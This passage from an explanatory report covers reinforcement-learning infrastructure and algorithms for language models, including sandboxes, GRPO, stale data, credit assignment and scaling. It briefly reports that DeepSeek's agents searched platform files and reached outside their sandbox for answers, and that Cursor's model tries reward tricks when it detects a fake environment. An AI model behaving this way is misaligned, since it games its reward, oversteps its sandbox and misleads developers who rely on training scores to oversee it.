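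Keeping such a system running is a large part of the work. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the platform that runs sandboxes for DeepSeek's models in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. They warn that when a supporting service fails, such as the server that supplies software packages, attempts fail with it and the model gets a low score for a failure it didn't cause. DeepSeek also routinely interrupts its training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. An interruption used to end the program conducting each attempt, and DeepSeek had to reconstruct the attempt's progress from a log of commands. Since DeepSeek's V4.1 model, that program has run on separate machines, so a paused attempt can continue where it stopped.

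### Numbers of attempts and sandboxes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 512 attempts per step. A run in *Stale but Stable* (2026) used 4,096 attempts per round, 16 at each of 256 mathematics problems, for a total of about 2.2 million over 544 rounds. For coding agents, Dzhulgakov gave 16 and 128 as examples of the number of attempts at one task.

Agents that use tools also need sandboxes. DeepSeek's largest jobs request up to 32,000 of them. One unit of its platform, with about 160 server nodes, starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and has around 380,000 running at its peak. Cursor manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each of its clusters. It is possible to run this many because a sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next action. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use 5% or less of the processor capacity they request, and one node can hold 3,200 of the lighter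 kind.

By this measure, language models have reached the scale of the game agents. AlphaStar's 12 agents together played 192,000 matches at once. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play over ten months come to about 150 years a day. DeepSeek's sandboxes run for a median of about 16 minutes, so 3 million a day add up to roughly 90 years of running time, and probably more, since a few last for hours. The DeepSeek figures cover evaluation as well as training, and more than one job at a time, so they overstate the scale of any single run.

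AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts. But a single attempt by a coding agent can use hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, according to Robinson (2025) in *Building Cursor Composer*. If each token counts as an action, that is at least ten times as many actions as in a game of Dota 2.

Language models also practise in far more varied settings. AlphaZero's chess games all had the same rules. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's platform used more than 155,000 task-specific workspaces, each with its own code and supporting software. Half of the container images, the packaged files for one common type of sandbox, served three sandboxes or fewer within a job. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, mentions more than 10,000 environments for software engineering alone. Language-model developers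 therefore have to build and maintain thousands of environments, rather than perfecting one simulator and copying it as a game developer could.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

The simplest schedule is synchronous. The next batch begins only after the generators have finished every attempt in the current one and the trainer has updated the weights. Every attempt therefore comes from the current weights, as the basic mathematics assumes, but machines that finish early sit idle.

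Suppose 1,000 machines each make one attempt, and the attempts take 8 minutes on average but the slowest takes 60. The attempts need 8,000 machine-minutes of work, but the batch occupies the machines for 60,000, so they are busy about 13% of the time. The trainer is idle for the whole hour.

In practice, the slowest attempt can take even longer. About 1% of DeepSeek's sandboxes last more than three hours. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of taking that long, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one that does. For a batch of 512, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or more than 99%, so almost every batch would take over three hours, even though the typical attempt takes about 16 minutes.

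One remedy is to cut long attempts short. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, an attempt ends when the model completes the task or reaches a limit on turns or time. In the hypothetical example, a 20-minute limit could keep the machines busy for up to 40% of the time, but the model would get no practice at finishing tasks that need longer.

Another remedy is to make the attempts faster. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) saves the results of tool calls that recur across attempts, so that later attempts can reuse them. It also runs likely tool calls before the model requests them, and restores the sandbox to its earlier state if the guess was wrong. This reduced the time needed for attempts by 23%, which would shorten the hypothetical batch from 60 minutes to about 46. But if every attempt became faster by the same proportion,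 the machines would still be busy only 13% of the time.

Asynchronous training removes the wait. A generator that finishes one attempt starts another immediately, and the trainer updates the weights whenever enough scored attempts have arrived. In the hypothetical example, this would produce up to 7.5 times as many attempts per hour. Dzhulgakov estimates that synchronous training leaves half the capacity idle, while asynchronous training loses perhaps a few percent because its updates are less exact. Those are rough figures from a company that sells this kind of infrastructure, but other developers have also chosen asynchronous training. Zhipu AI adopted a fully asynchronous design for GLM-5 because synchronous training left its GPUs severely underused on long tasks, and Cursor used one for Composer 2.

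Language models have therefore adopted asynchronous training. OpenAI had already trained OpenAI Five this way, with some machines playing while others updated the weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also kept its recipe for the next version of its model, Composer 2.5, but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

### Learning from stale data

If an attempt takes 60 minutes and the trainer updates the weights every 10 minutes, the attempt is six versions out of date when it ends. Engineers call such data stale. It is no longer on-policy because an older version of the model produced some or all of it.

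Stale data over-represents actions that the old policy chose more often than the current one does. Suppose the old policy chose a command 40% of the time and the current policy chooses it 10% of the time. The command then appears four times as often in stale attempts as in fresh ones, so the update counts it four times too heavily. The standard correction multiplies the command's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

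The correction can go wrong when the ratio is large. If the old weights chose a command 1% of the time and the current weights choose it 50% of the time, the ratio is 50, and a single lucky attempt could dominate the update. Developers therefore restrict the ratio, although this makes the correction inexact. GLM-5's training restricts it token by token, with a lower limit below 1 and an upper limit above it. It uses the probabilities that the generators recorded when they produced the text, so the trainer doesn't need to keep old copies of the model. *Stale but Stable* proposes limits that adapt to how stale the data is, and tests them on a 30-billion-weight model with lags of one and eight trainer steps.

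Cursor mainly tries to prevent stale data. Its generators can load new weights in the middle of an attempt, so the later part of a long attempt comes from a more recent policy. The attempt then mixes behaviour from several versions of the model, but the trainer has less staleness to correct.

A system can also discard the stalest attempts. Discarding by age alone would be a mistake, because the longest attempts are often at the hardest tasks, where the model most needs practice. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time it takes to generate an attempt from the time the attempt then waits for the trainer. With an update every 10 minutes, an attempt that takes 40 minutes to generate and waits for 20 falls four versions behind during generation and two more in the queue. The paper's method counts the waiting time in full but adjusts the penalty for generation time according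 to how far the policy has drifted on the attempt's earlier text. The number of finished attempts in the queue determines how many it rejects. On mathematics problems, this method gave better results than asynchronous training with no filter and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves. The experiments did not include hours-long coding tasks, where the bias against long attempts would matter most.

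Even with identical weights, the generators and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token. Computers round the numbers they work with, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Kimi K2.5's design amplifies these differences because a routing step selects 8 of 384 subnetworks, called experts, for each token, and a tiny rounding difference can change the selection. The trainer might then adjust an expert that had no part in producing the token. Cursor's generators therefore record which experts they used, and the trainer normally uses the same ones. Small numerical choices can also make a run fail. With one low-precision number format, Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division made training diverge after roughly 100 steps.

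### Environments that developers can copy and reset

Sixteen attempts at a task are comparable only if they all start from the same state. If one sandbox had a working database and another didn't, a difference in score might have nothing to do with the model's actions. The environment therefore has to be replayable, as games are by design, meaning that developers can copy it, reset it and run it again from the same state.

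Software projects meet this requirement nearly as well, because they consist of files and programs. Cursor can copy a running sandbox, including its memory. DeepSeek considers it impractical to build all its environments by hand, so it has agents install the software. It then removes leftover data that might contain reference answers and saves a snapshot from which later sandboxes can start. Removing the data is necessary, since Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek found that agents searched the platform's own files for answers and looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions. DeepSeek responded by restricting each sandbox's access to files and networks.

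The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), uses replayability to explain why computer use had progressed more slowly than coding. In computer use, a model operates websites and applications as a person would. The results are often easy to check, since an online order either went through or did not, but the tasks are hard to replay. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Even if Amazon allowed them, one agent's order could change the stock that the next agent sees.

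Patel proposes building clones of common websites and applications. This took a lot of labour when Patel wrote in June 2026, but Patel expects computer use to improve rapidly once models can write faithful clones themselves. The argument is plausible, but slow progress in computer use doesn't establish it, because Patel acknowledges other causes. Models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context.

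Copying is no longer a serious obstacle for software that a developer can install. DeepSeek's platform supports computer use and can run full operating systems, including Android, from prepared snapshots. Each of Cursor's sandboxes can include a browser and a graphical interface, and BunshinRL copies the state of the graphical interface along with the running programs. Developers can therefore have models practise computer use in parallel, but these systems don't show how much models have improved at it.

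Live websites remain harder to copy. An airline's booking site runs on the airline's servers, so a developer has to build an imitation. Cursor had an easier problem because its model would work in Cursor's own product. It ran a second copy of its servers for training, with the same tools that users have. The obstacle can be much greater outside software. Patel points out that nobody can rerun an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times. Whether practice on replayable tasks would help with such work is a separate question.

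An imitation also has to resemble the original closely enough that the model behaves as it would in real use. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer at Cursor, says that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and that it then behaves differently than in production, trying tricks to get a higher reward. His account is anecdotal and gives no figure for how often this happens, but it fits the evidence that some models recognise tests. If he is right, a rising training score partly reflects tricks that don't carry over to real work.

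Cursor tries to make the difference between its training sandboxes and its product hard to notice. For example, it filters the sandboxes' internet traffic at a low level of the network, without the visible settings that normally direct traffic through a filter. But it deliberately makes some things different, such as checking tool calls more strictly in training to encourage precision. An exact copy of the product might therefore not be the best training environment, even if Cursor could build one.

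### Total computation

OpenAI estimated that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. 10²⁶ operations is about 1,500 times OpenAI Five's total. Even if OpenAI's figure left out some of the computation used to play the games, the difference would still be large.

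The 10²⁶ figure is an upper limit for most of the models, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest Claude models could have used more without contradicting McCandlish. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', so other companies may need more compute for similar results.

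All of OpenAI Five's training compute was for reinforcement learning, whereas a language model's also includes pretraining. Published details of open models allow rough estimates of each. Processing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, and training on it takes about six. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the larger V4-Pro model uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

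For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning, using a network that applies 37 billion weights to each token. If its answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, generating them and training on them took about 8 × 37 billion × 5.3 million × 10,000, or 1.6 × 10²², operations.

| Training | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | About 1.6 × 10²² | Estimate that assumes 10,000 tokens per answer |
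| OpenAI Five, all reinforcement learning | About 6.7 × 10²² | OpenAI's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Estimate from weights in use and tokens |
| Most Claude models released in 2026, all training | Under 10²⁶ | McCandlish's statement |

On this estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a quarter as much computation as OpenAI Five. Later runs on long coding tasks probably used much more, but these figures don't show how much of a current Claude model's total computation goes to reinforcement learning.

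The split of computing power between generating attempts and learning from them has changed too. AlphaZero's developers used far more chips to play than to update the weights, partly because it ran a tree search before each move. Cassano calls it a myth that language models need far more computation to generate attempts than to train on them. In theory, fully efficient generators would need a third as many GPUs as the trainer, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it once. But Dzhulgakov says the conventional allocation is two thirds of a cluster for generation and one third for training.

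The effect of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on its share of the total. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports from the same post that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. But the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from changes after pretraining, and reinforcement learning was the main one.

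## Turning attempts into weight updates

Once the attempts at a task have scores, the trainer has to work out how to change the weights. Developers of language models use the policy gradient, the same rule that adjusted the single weight in the counter game, but they apply it to billions of weights at once. The rule takes only a few lines to derive.

### The policy gradient

Let y be a complete attempt at a task, r(y) its reward, and π(y) the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, produces that attempt. Training should raise the average reward over all possible attempts:

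J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

A given attempt earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so the weights affect J only through the probabilities. The slope of J, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

This sum runs over every text the model could write, which is far too many to compute. The way around this is to multiply and divide each term by π(y). Since ∇π(y) / π(y) is the slope of log π(y), the result is

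∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Each term now has the weight π(y), so the sum is an average over the model's own attempts. The trainer can estimate it by sampling attempts and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y) over them. This requires each attempt's score, but not the details of how the checker or the sandbox works.

The formula can be checked on the counter game. While both sides move at random, opening with one counter earns an average reward of +0.5, and opening with two earns 0. Half the games open with one, and the slope for that action is 0.5, so these games contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Games that open with two contribute nothing on average. With a step size of 0.4, w rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 per game.

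For a language model, π(y) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, so log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. The reward multiplies every term. Text from the environment, such as the output of a command, adds no terms because the model did not write it.

The trainer can also subtract a fixed number b from every reward. This leaves the average update the same, but a good choice of b makes individual updates less noisy. The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1, so the extra term, b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), is b times the slope of a constant, which is zero. Suppose a model solves a task nine times out of ten, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without b, training pushes up all nine successes, and the failure has no effect. With b = 0.9, training pushes each success up slightly (+0.1) and the failure down strongly (−0.9).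 The difference r − b is called the attempt's advantage.

### GRPO

A sensible b is the reward the model can expect on the task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, estimates this by making several attempts at the same task and taking their mean reward. The advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + δ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

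Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the update pushes the model towards what the correct attempts did and away from what the others did. Rarer successes get a larger push. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

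If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is common on hard tasks, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. Partly for this reason, developers look for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

The advantages then go into the quantity that training maximises. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a version close to this:

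J = average over tasks of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Âᵢ)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and t indexes them. The ratio ρᵢₜ corrects for stale data by dividing token t's new probability by its old one. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, for example 0.8 and 1.2. Taking the smaller of the two products removes the incentive for large changes. With those limits, once a token in a correct attempt has become 20% more likely, its term stops growing and training stops raising its probability. The original GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, as AlphaStar's training did, but several large-scale recipes omit this penalty.

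Dividing by |yᵢ| has the side effect of penalizing long wrong answers less per token. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in one of 1,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues got the best final results when they gave each task, rather than each attempt, equal weight. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference in their experiments.

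### One score for thousands of steps

OpenAI Five was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets a finer signal from a value network, or critic, that forecasts the final result from the current position. An action's advantage depends on how the game went afterwards compared with that forecast. If the forecast falls from a 60% chance of winning to 45% during a fight, the drop counts against the actions in that fight, even if the team recovers and wins. GRPO compares each whole attempt with a single baseline, the group's mean reward for the task.

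Developers once trained language models with critics too. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that they originally trained chatbots on human preferences with PPO, following the recipe behind the first ChatGPT. The critic, or value network, in that recipe is typically as large as the model itself, so a developer has to store, run and train a second network. DeepSeek designed GRPO to avoid this extra memory and computation, and many reasoning recipes have followed it. Under this report's grades, the value network counts as adopted, although many developers have since dropped it.

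They seem to have lost little on short tasks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the same 7-billion-weight model with six algorithms on the same mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 26.8% with PPO and to 25.1% with GRPO.

Assigning credit to individual actions is harder in long tasks. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes how GRPO, when used to train an agent over many turns, applies the same advantage to every token the agent produced. If a coding agent finds the right file on turn 12 but deletes a necessary function on turn 40 and fails, training discourages both actions equally. Such errors average out, but this can take many attempts. If a decision raises the chance of success from 40% to 50%, it takes about 400 attempts, half with the decision and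 half without, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. An accurate critic could detect the improvement immediately.

### Dividing the credit

In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to restore finer credit. The most direct is to bring back the critic in a smaller form. *VETTA* (2026) builds one from some of the layers of the model's own starting checkpoint. This critic makes one forecast before each turn and another before each token, and the method combines the two. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on turns because critics' forecasts stay fairly stable while the agent writes and change mainly when the environment responds. It sets an advantage for each turn and lets it vary between tokens without changing the turn's average.

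*TRACE* (2026) rewards individual tool calls without using a critic. After each call, it gives a frozen model the record of the attempt so far and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If a search raises that probability from 1% to 8%, the turn is rewarded, while a redundant second search that leaves it at 8% gets almost no reward. Training uses the final score as well as these partial rewards. The method requires a known correct answer, so it suits research questions better than open-ended software work, where many different programs would pass.

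Other methods use weaker clues about which steps mattered. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps against rubrics, so it can make the same mistakes as any judge. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how surprising each response was, meaning how improbable it was under the model that wrote it, and divides by the average for the attempt. A response twice as surprising as average scores 2, and the score determines how the method mixes two estimates of that step's advantage. This takes almost no extra compute, because the system has already recorded the probabilities. But a surprising step may be unimportant, and the score will be low for a disastrous mistake if the model gave it a high probability.

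Methods for assigning credit to steps within long agent tasks therefore remain confined to research, unless a developer discloses that it used one to train a released model. Assigning this credit is also less clearly a research problem than it was, because the critic is a known method and the main objection to it was the computing resources it required.

### How results grow with computation

For pretraining, developers have long had formulas that predict how much a given increase in computation will help. Khatri and colleagues tried to find one for reinforcement learning, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the share of held-out problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

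R(C) = R₀ + (R∞ − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting score, and R∞ is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, which is close to the value measured for the paper's best recipe, the model makes 90% of the gain by three times C_mid and 99% by about ten times C_mid.

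The ScaleRL recipe combined existing techniques and was tested in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-weight model. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For comparison, the ScaleRL paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about the same number of GPU-hours on older chips, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining.

The ceiling depends on the model, the data and the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with more precise numbers, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed early progress. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. The study's accurate predictions apply to problems from the same collection as the training set, mostly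 in mathematics, and it did not cover agents that work over many turns.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME problems, o1's accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Giving the finished model 100 times as much computation to answer the problems raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. By this measure, a developer needs 10,000 times as much training to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases added little to total training computation only because reinforcement learning began as a tiny fraction of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much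 computation as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord gave a possible reason in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pretraining, each token of text supplies perhaps three bits of information. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per attempt, when success and failure are equally likely, and an average of 0.29 bits at a 5% success rate. Even at one bit per attempt, a 10,000-token attempt supplies about 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining does, and a million-token attempt about 3 million times less.

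Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website. Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of learning more than its depth, so models improve on the tasks they practise but gain less elsewhere.

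The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning improves a model beyond the tasks it trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model and an open Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Meta reported a better result for a released model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), where accuracy on tasks outside the training set rose smoothly as reinforcement learning continued. On the training tasks, success rates grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Such growth is predictable, but each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps. Meta's result is compatible with Ord's complaint.

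Ord expected the gains that took relatively little compute to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. But his slopes come from OpenAI's recipes of 2024 and 2025, and a developer can also improve the recipe, the tasks or the pretrained model. Ord estimated that pretraining the models he studied took around 10²⁵ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than ten times that amount in total, which suggests that such improvements contributed a lot.

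In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the language-model training pipeline in chess, where they could repeat it many times. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The better a network predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. Networks pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For one small network, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. A 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same general pattern.

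Cheng and colleagues fitted two of these curves to the first 200 steps of training and then continued to step 350. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. One run kept improving with the logarithm of computation, while another, trained on a slightly different mixture of tasks, began to level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single straight-line law that held throughout training in Craftax, a survival game, and concluded that no such law should be expected for arbitrary environments. Developers can forecast a particular run from its early stages, but they can't yet predict what reinforcement learning will achieve in a new kind of task before training on it.

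### New ability or greater reliability

The curves do not show whether the model can solve new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. A model that used to solve a problem once in 50 attempts and now solves it every time is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. To test for this difference, Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure known as pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

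Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while a trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model solves about 10%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all of them, while the trained model still solves 60%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which were among the 23. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers and found at least one sound solution for most of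 the problems. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's level.

Later results are mixed. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate before and after reinforcement learning. BoxNet is a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solves. The last row comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

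| Experiment | Model and problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, training problems | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% (k = 256) |
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, new problems of the same kind | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (k = 256) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (k = 1,024) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% → 19.3% | 30.0% → 40.0% (k = 16) |

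One objection to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early, as their longest reported run in this comparison lasted 450 steps. ProRL, as Khatri and colleagues summarise it, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. But more steps eventually stopped helping. *BroRL* (2025) started from a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics score peaked at 62.08 and then declined when training continued in the same way, but rose to 63.03 when the model made 512 attempts at each task. Wider exploration therefore helped by less than a point, and these average scores don't show whether the model solved anything its base model never could.

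In another reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving small steps the model can already perform lets it combine them into long solutions that it could not, in practice, produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time.

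The disagreement is partly about definitions. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether an ability is "already there" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that pass@k at large k is a natural but imperfect measure of what a base model can reason about.

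Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions, using a language model to sort the answers by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect if it mainly makes the model favor strategies that already work. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

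Sixteen samples from the base model are too few to prove that a strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the sixteen samples will contain it. Cheng and colleagues also prove that changing only how often a model picks its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k. It rises when training makes a rare but valid strategy common, and falls when training suppresses a strategy that some other problem needs. In their experiments, adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training reversed the direction of change on one coding test. Changes in how often the model uses each strategy therefore explain both sides' measurements without requiring new strategies, although they don't rule new strategies out.

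The work of Zhang and colleagues shows most clearly how little needs to change. They let a base model write the solutions but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else chose a few of its tokens. Its own first choices at the same positions recovered only about half of the improvement, so it could not choose those tokens as well itself. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so ordinary training had also removed some useful variety.

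These experiments support Yue and colleagues on short runs in subjects that the base model already handles, where reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable and often somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve. They do not support a general limit, because where success was rare at the start, training has let models solve problems that they could not solve before in a thousand attempts. All the models in these experiments were small by current standards. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose along with its single-attempt accuracy, which is encouraging for larger runs, but 16 attempts are too few to test the claim about large k.

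### Starting from human text

AlphaZero began with random play, which Shen and colleagues consider impractical for language models because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward. A language model may choose from 100,000 tokens at each step, so random choices would produce a particular four-token answer once in 10²⁰ attempts. GRPO would therefore have no successes to learn from. Self-play in a board game avoids this problem because one of the two random players wins unless the game is drawn, and training can reinforce the winner's moves.

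Training on human text gets a language model past this obstacle, but Yue and colleagues argue that it also keeps the model's search close to solutions it already rates as likely. Most attempts that stray further are nonsense and earn no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that no attempt succeeds on the problems that most need new reasoning, so the model needs outside help, such as easier problems first, before it can learn anything from reward.

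Shen and colleagues could observe this in chess, where they knew the right move in every position. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the network's top three, which most people would call discovery, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the network already preferred. The networks learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. AlphaZero's tree search could give its network a better move to learn from even when the network's own first choice was wrong, whereas GRPO can only select among attempts that the model has already made.

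## Spending computation on a single problem

AlphaZero's tree search spent extra computation on every position to find better moves for the network to imitate. Language models also spend extra computation on hard problems, but mostly by writing at length, and their training uses the resulting gains differently.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own search

AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability, P, and each position a forecast of the result. The search runs simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every position on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

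Q + c · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, and N_all is the number that took any move from the position. Q is the average forecast over the positions the move led to, and c sets how widely the search explores. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the search updates Q for each move along the line.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. The moves look equally good at first, so the first 100 simulations follow the network's probabilities and visit them 60, 30 and 10 times. By then the search has looked deep enough for the averages to separate, and Q is 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.2 for C. The scores are now:

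- A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.20
- B: 0.4 + 0.3 × 10 / 31 = 0.50
- C: −0.2 + 0.1 × 10 / 11 = −0.11

The next simulation therefore takes B. If the averages don't change, the 699 simulations after it also take B, and the final counts are 60, 730 and 10. Dividing by 800 gives 7.5%, 91.25% and 1.25%. These are the search probabilities π in AlphaZero's training formula. Training moves the network's own probabilities towards them, so B's probability rises from 30% and A's falls from 60%. Counts are a safer target than the averages because a move that the search has visited only once may have a high average by luck.

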